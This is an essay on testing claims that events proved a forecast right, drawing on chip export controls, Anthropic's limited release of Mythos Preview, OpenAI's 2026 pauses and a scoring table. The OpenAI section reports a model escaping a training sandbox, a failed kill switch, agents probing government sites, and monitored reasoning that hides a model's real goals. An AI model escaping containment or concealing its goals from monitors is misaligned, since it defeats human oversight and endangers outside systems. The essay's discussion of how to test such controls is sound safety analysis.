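In October 2022 the American government barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Supporters expected this to slow Chinese AI. Critics expected China to find a way around the ban, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2023 that if China couldn't buy American chips it would build its own. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, and said the final training run cost under $6 million.

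Critics took this as proof that the controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, while supporters took it as proof that the controls mattered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, and that such savings were normal for the industry. DeepSeek's founder had himself said that his company's problem was the chip ban rather than money. The two sides have repeated the argument over later Chinese models.

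Supporters and critics of the chip controls can both claim that V3 proved them right because neither said beforehand how large a gap to expect. A supporter who predicted only that China would be slower can count any gap as a success, and a critic can count any good Chinese model as a failure of the controls. The result also has several other explanations. V3 was trained on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington didn't ban them until a year later, so the controls may not have been tight enough yet. Smuggled chips could have helped, and so could training on the outputs of American models, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Or DeepSeek's engineers might have found the same savings with unlimited chips and used those savings to build a better model.

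Records of which chips each Chinese lab had, and when, would help distinguish between some of these explanations. The controls slowed any lab that cancelled or shrank training runs for lack of chips, however good its finished models were, but did little if labs had all the chips they wanted. Huang's forecast that China would make its own chips needs other evidence, such as whether Chinese chip production grew faster than was planned before October 2022, because DeepSeek succeeded with Nvidia chips. Washington has tightened the rules and later relaxed some of them, so anyone who calls "the controls" a success should say which version they mean.

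### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure important software. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Anthropic argued that releasing the model widely before defenders had used it would let malicious hackers do unprecedented damage. Some security experts thought older models could do much the same, and Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. By June, sceptics could add that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that no catastrophe had followed.

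Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons that made the two models look equal used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. In one of the institute's simulated attacks, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed every attempt. The calm after GPT-5.5's launch is therefore weak evidence about what would have followed a public release of Mythos Preview.

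The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

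Researchers could settle that dispute by giving older models the same code and the same budget. It is harder to find out whether the restriction prevented any attacks. They could compare organisations that had early access with similar ones that didn't, but when one organisation repairs widely used software it protects the others too, as the patches protected Italy. They could instead take the flaws that early users repaired and check whether attackers later targeted systems whose owners hadn't installed the repairs. If so, early access probably protected the owners who had installed them. To credit the restriction itself, researchers would also need reason to think that attackers with Mythos Preview would have exploited those flaws before they were repaired.

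The episode also shows how differently people treat their own forecasts. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who guessed that a public release would bring "some advancements" but far less than Anthropic implied. Nobody can score this forecast, because Anthropic didn't release the model publicly and "some" has no upper limit. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* has a section headed "Everything Reinforces My Existing Predictions And Policy Preferences". The heading may be a joke, but it would suit much of the commentary. By contrast, Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that they had been at 50%, although he had presented an alarming video about the model himself.

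### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the July breach at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

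That supports the warning about Astra's abilities. The safeguards OpenAI built during the pause need a separate assessment. OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that no single compromise would give a model unauthorised internet access. On 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), whose headline adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, its second pause in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes.

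OpenAI had only started to introduce the August controls, and this environment may not have had them yet, so the escape doesn't necessarily show that they failed. They could also have helped without being enough to prevent it. The model gained only limited access and OpenAI began its pause the same day, whereas in July the company took about a week to discover what its models had done. But a less capable or less persistent model would also have done less damage, whatever the controls.

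To find out, OpenAI's engineers could rerun the September model in sealed copies of the environment, with the safeguards of July, August and November in turn, and see how far it gets. The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November could check the results if their agreements allow it. Other claims can be tested without waiting for an escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, claims for example that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A drill would show whether the second claim is true.

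A long period without alerts would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the models are behaving or that the monitors are missing misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on models' written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Testers can check how much the monitors miss by planting known examples of misbehaviour and counting how many are caught.

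We can't learn much about an industry-wide pause from either of OpenAI's pauses. In August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that "neither is stopping". Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said between OpenAI's two pauses that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", but two short pauses at one company can't show whether he was right.

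### A test for vindication

Someone who claims that events proved them right should be able to show four things:

1. They made the prediction beforehand, clearly enough that it could have failed.
2. Their rivals expected something else. In 1999 both camps thought that large organisations in English-speaking countries would cope, so a quiet night in London favoured neither. Italy was where they disagreed.
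3. The prediction came true for the reason they gave.
4. They have a credible account of what would have happened under the other policy, with evidence from outside their own theory.

Here is how some of the claims do:

| Prediction | Made beforehand? | Did rivals disagree? | Right for the reason given? | Credible alternative history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared places will get through 2000 without serious trouble | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly, from Italy and small firms |
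| Places without thorough repairs will suffer widespread failures in 2000 | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless nobody had written patches |
| Export controls will slow Chinese AI | Yes, but with no size or date | Yes | Unclear | Not yet |
| Cut off from American chips, China will build its own | Yes, but with no date | Yes | Not shown by DeepSeek | Not yet |
| Wide access to Mythos Preview would let hackers do unprecedented damage | Yes | Yes | Untested | Partly, from its lead in exploiting flaws |
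| Older models can do much the same as Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | Perhaps for finding flaws, not for exploiting them | Partly, from tests of older models |
| OpenAI's August controls will keep models off the internet | Yes | Unclear | No, unless they weren't yet in place | Not yet |

The year-2000 sceptics come closest to passing, but even they can't say what would have happened without the patches. People who warn about a danger often lack the fourth item, because if others act on the warning, nobody sees what would have happened if they hadn't. People who dismiss warnings are more likely to fail the third, since calm after a precaution doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary.

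Some sincere predictions can't be tested yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Neither a quiet 2027 nor an accident at one lab would be much evidence for or against that estimate. He and his critics would have to name an earlier event on which their predictions differ. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that labs document their safety reasoning before continuing a frontier training run, and those documents would be a good place to record such disagreements. If a lab and a critic recorded different estimates of how often a model would attempt to escape, the training run would provide some evidence about whose estimate was better.
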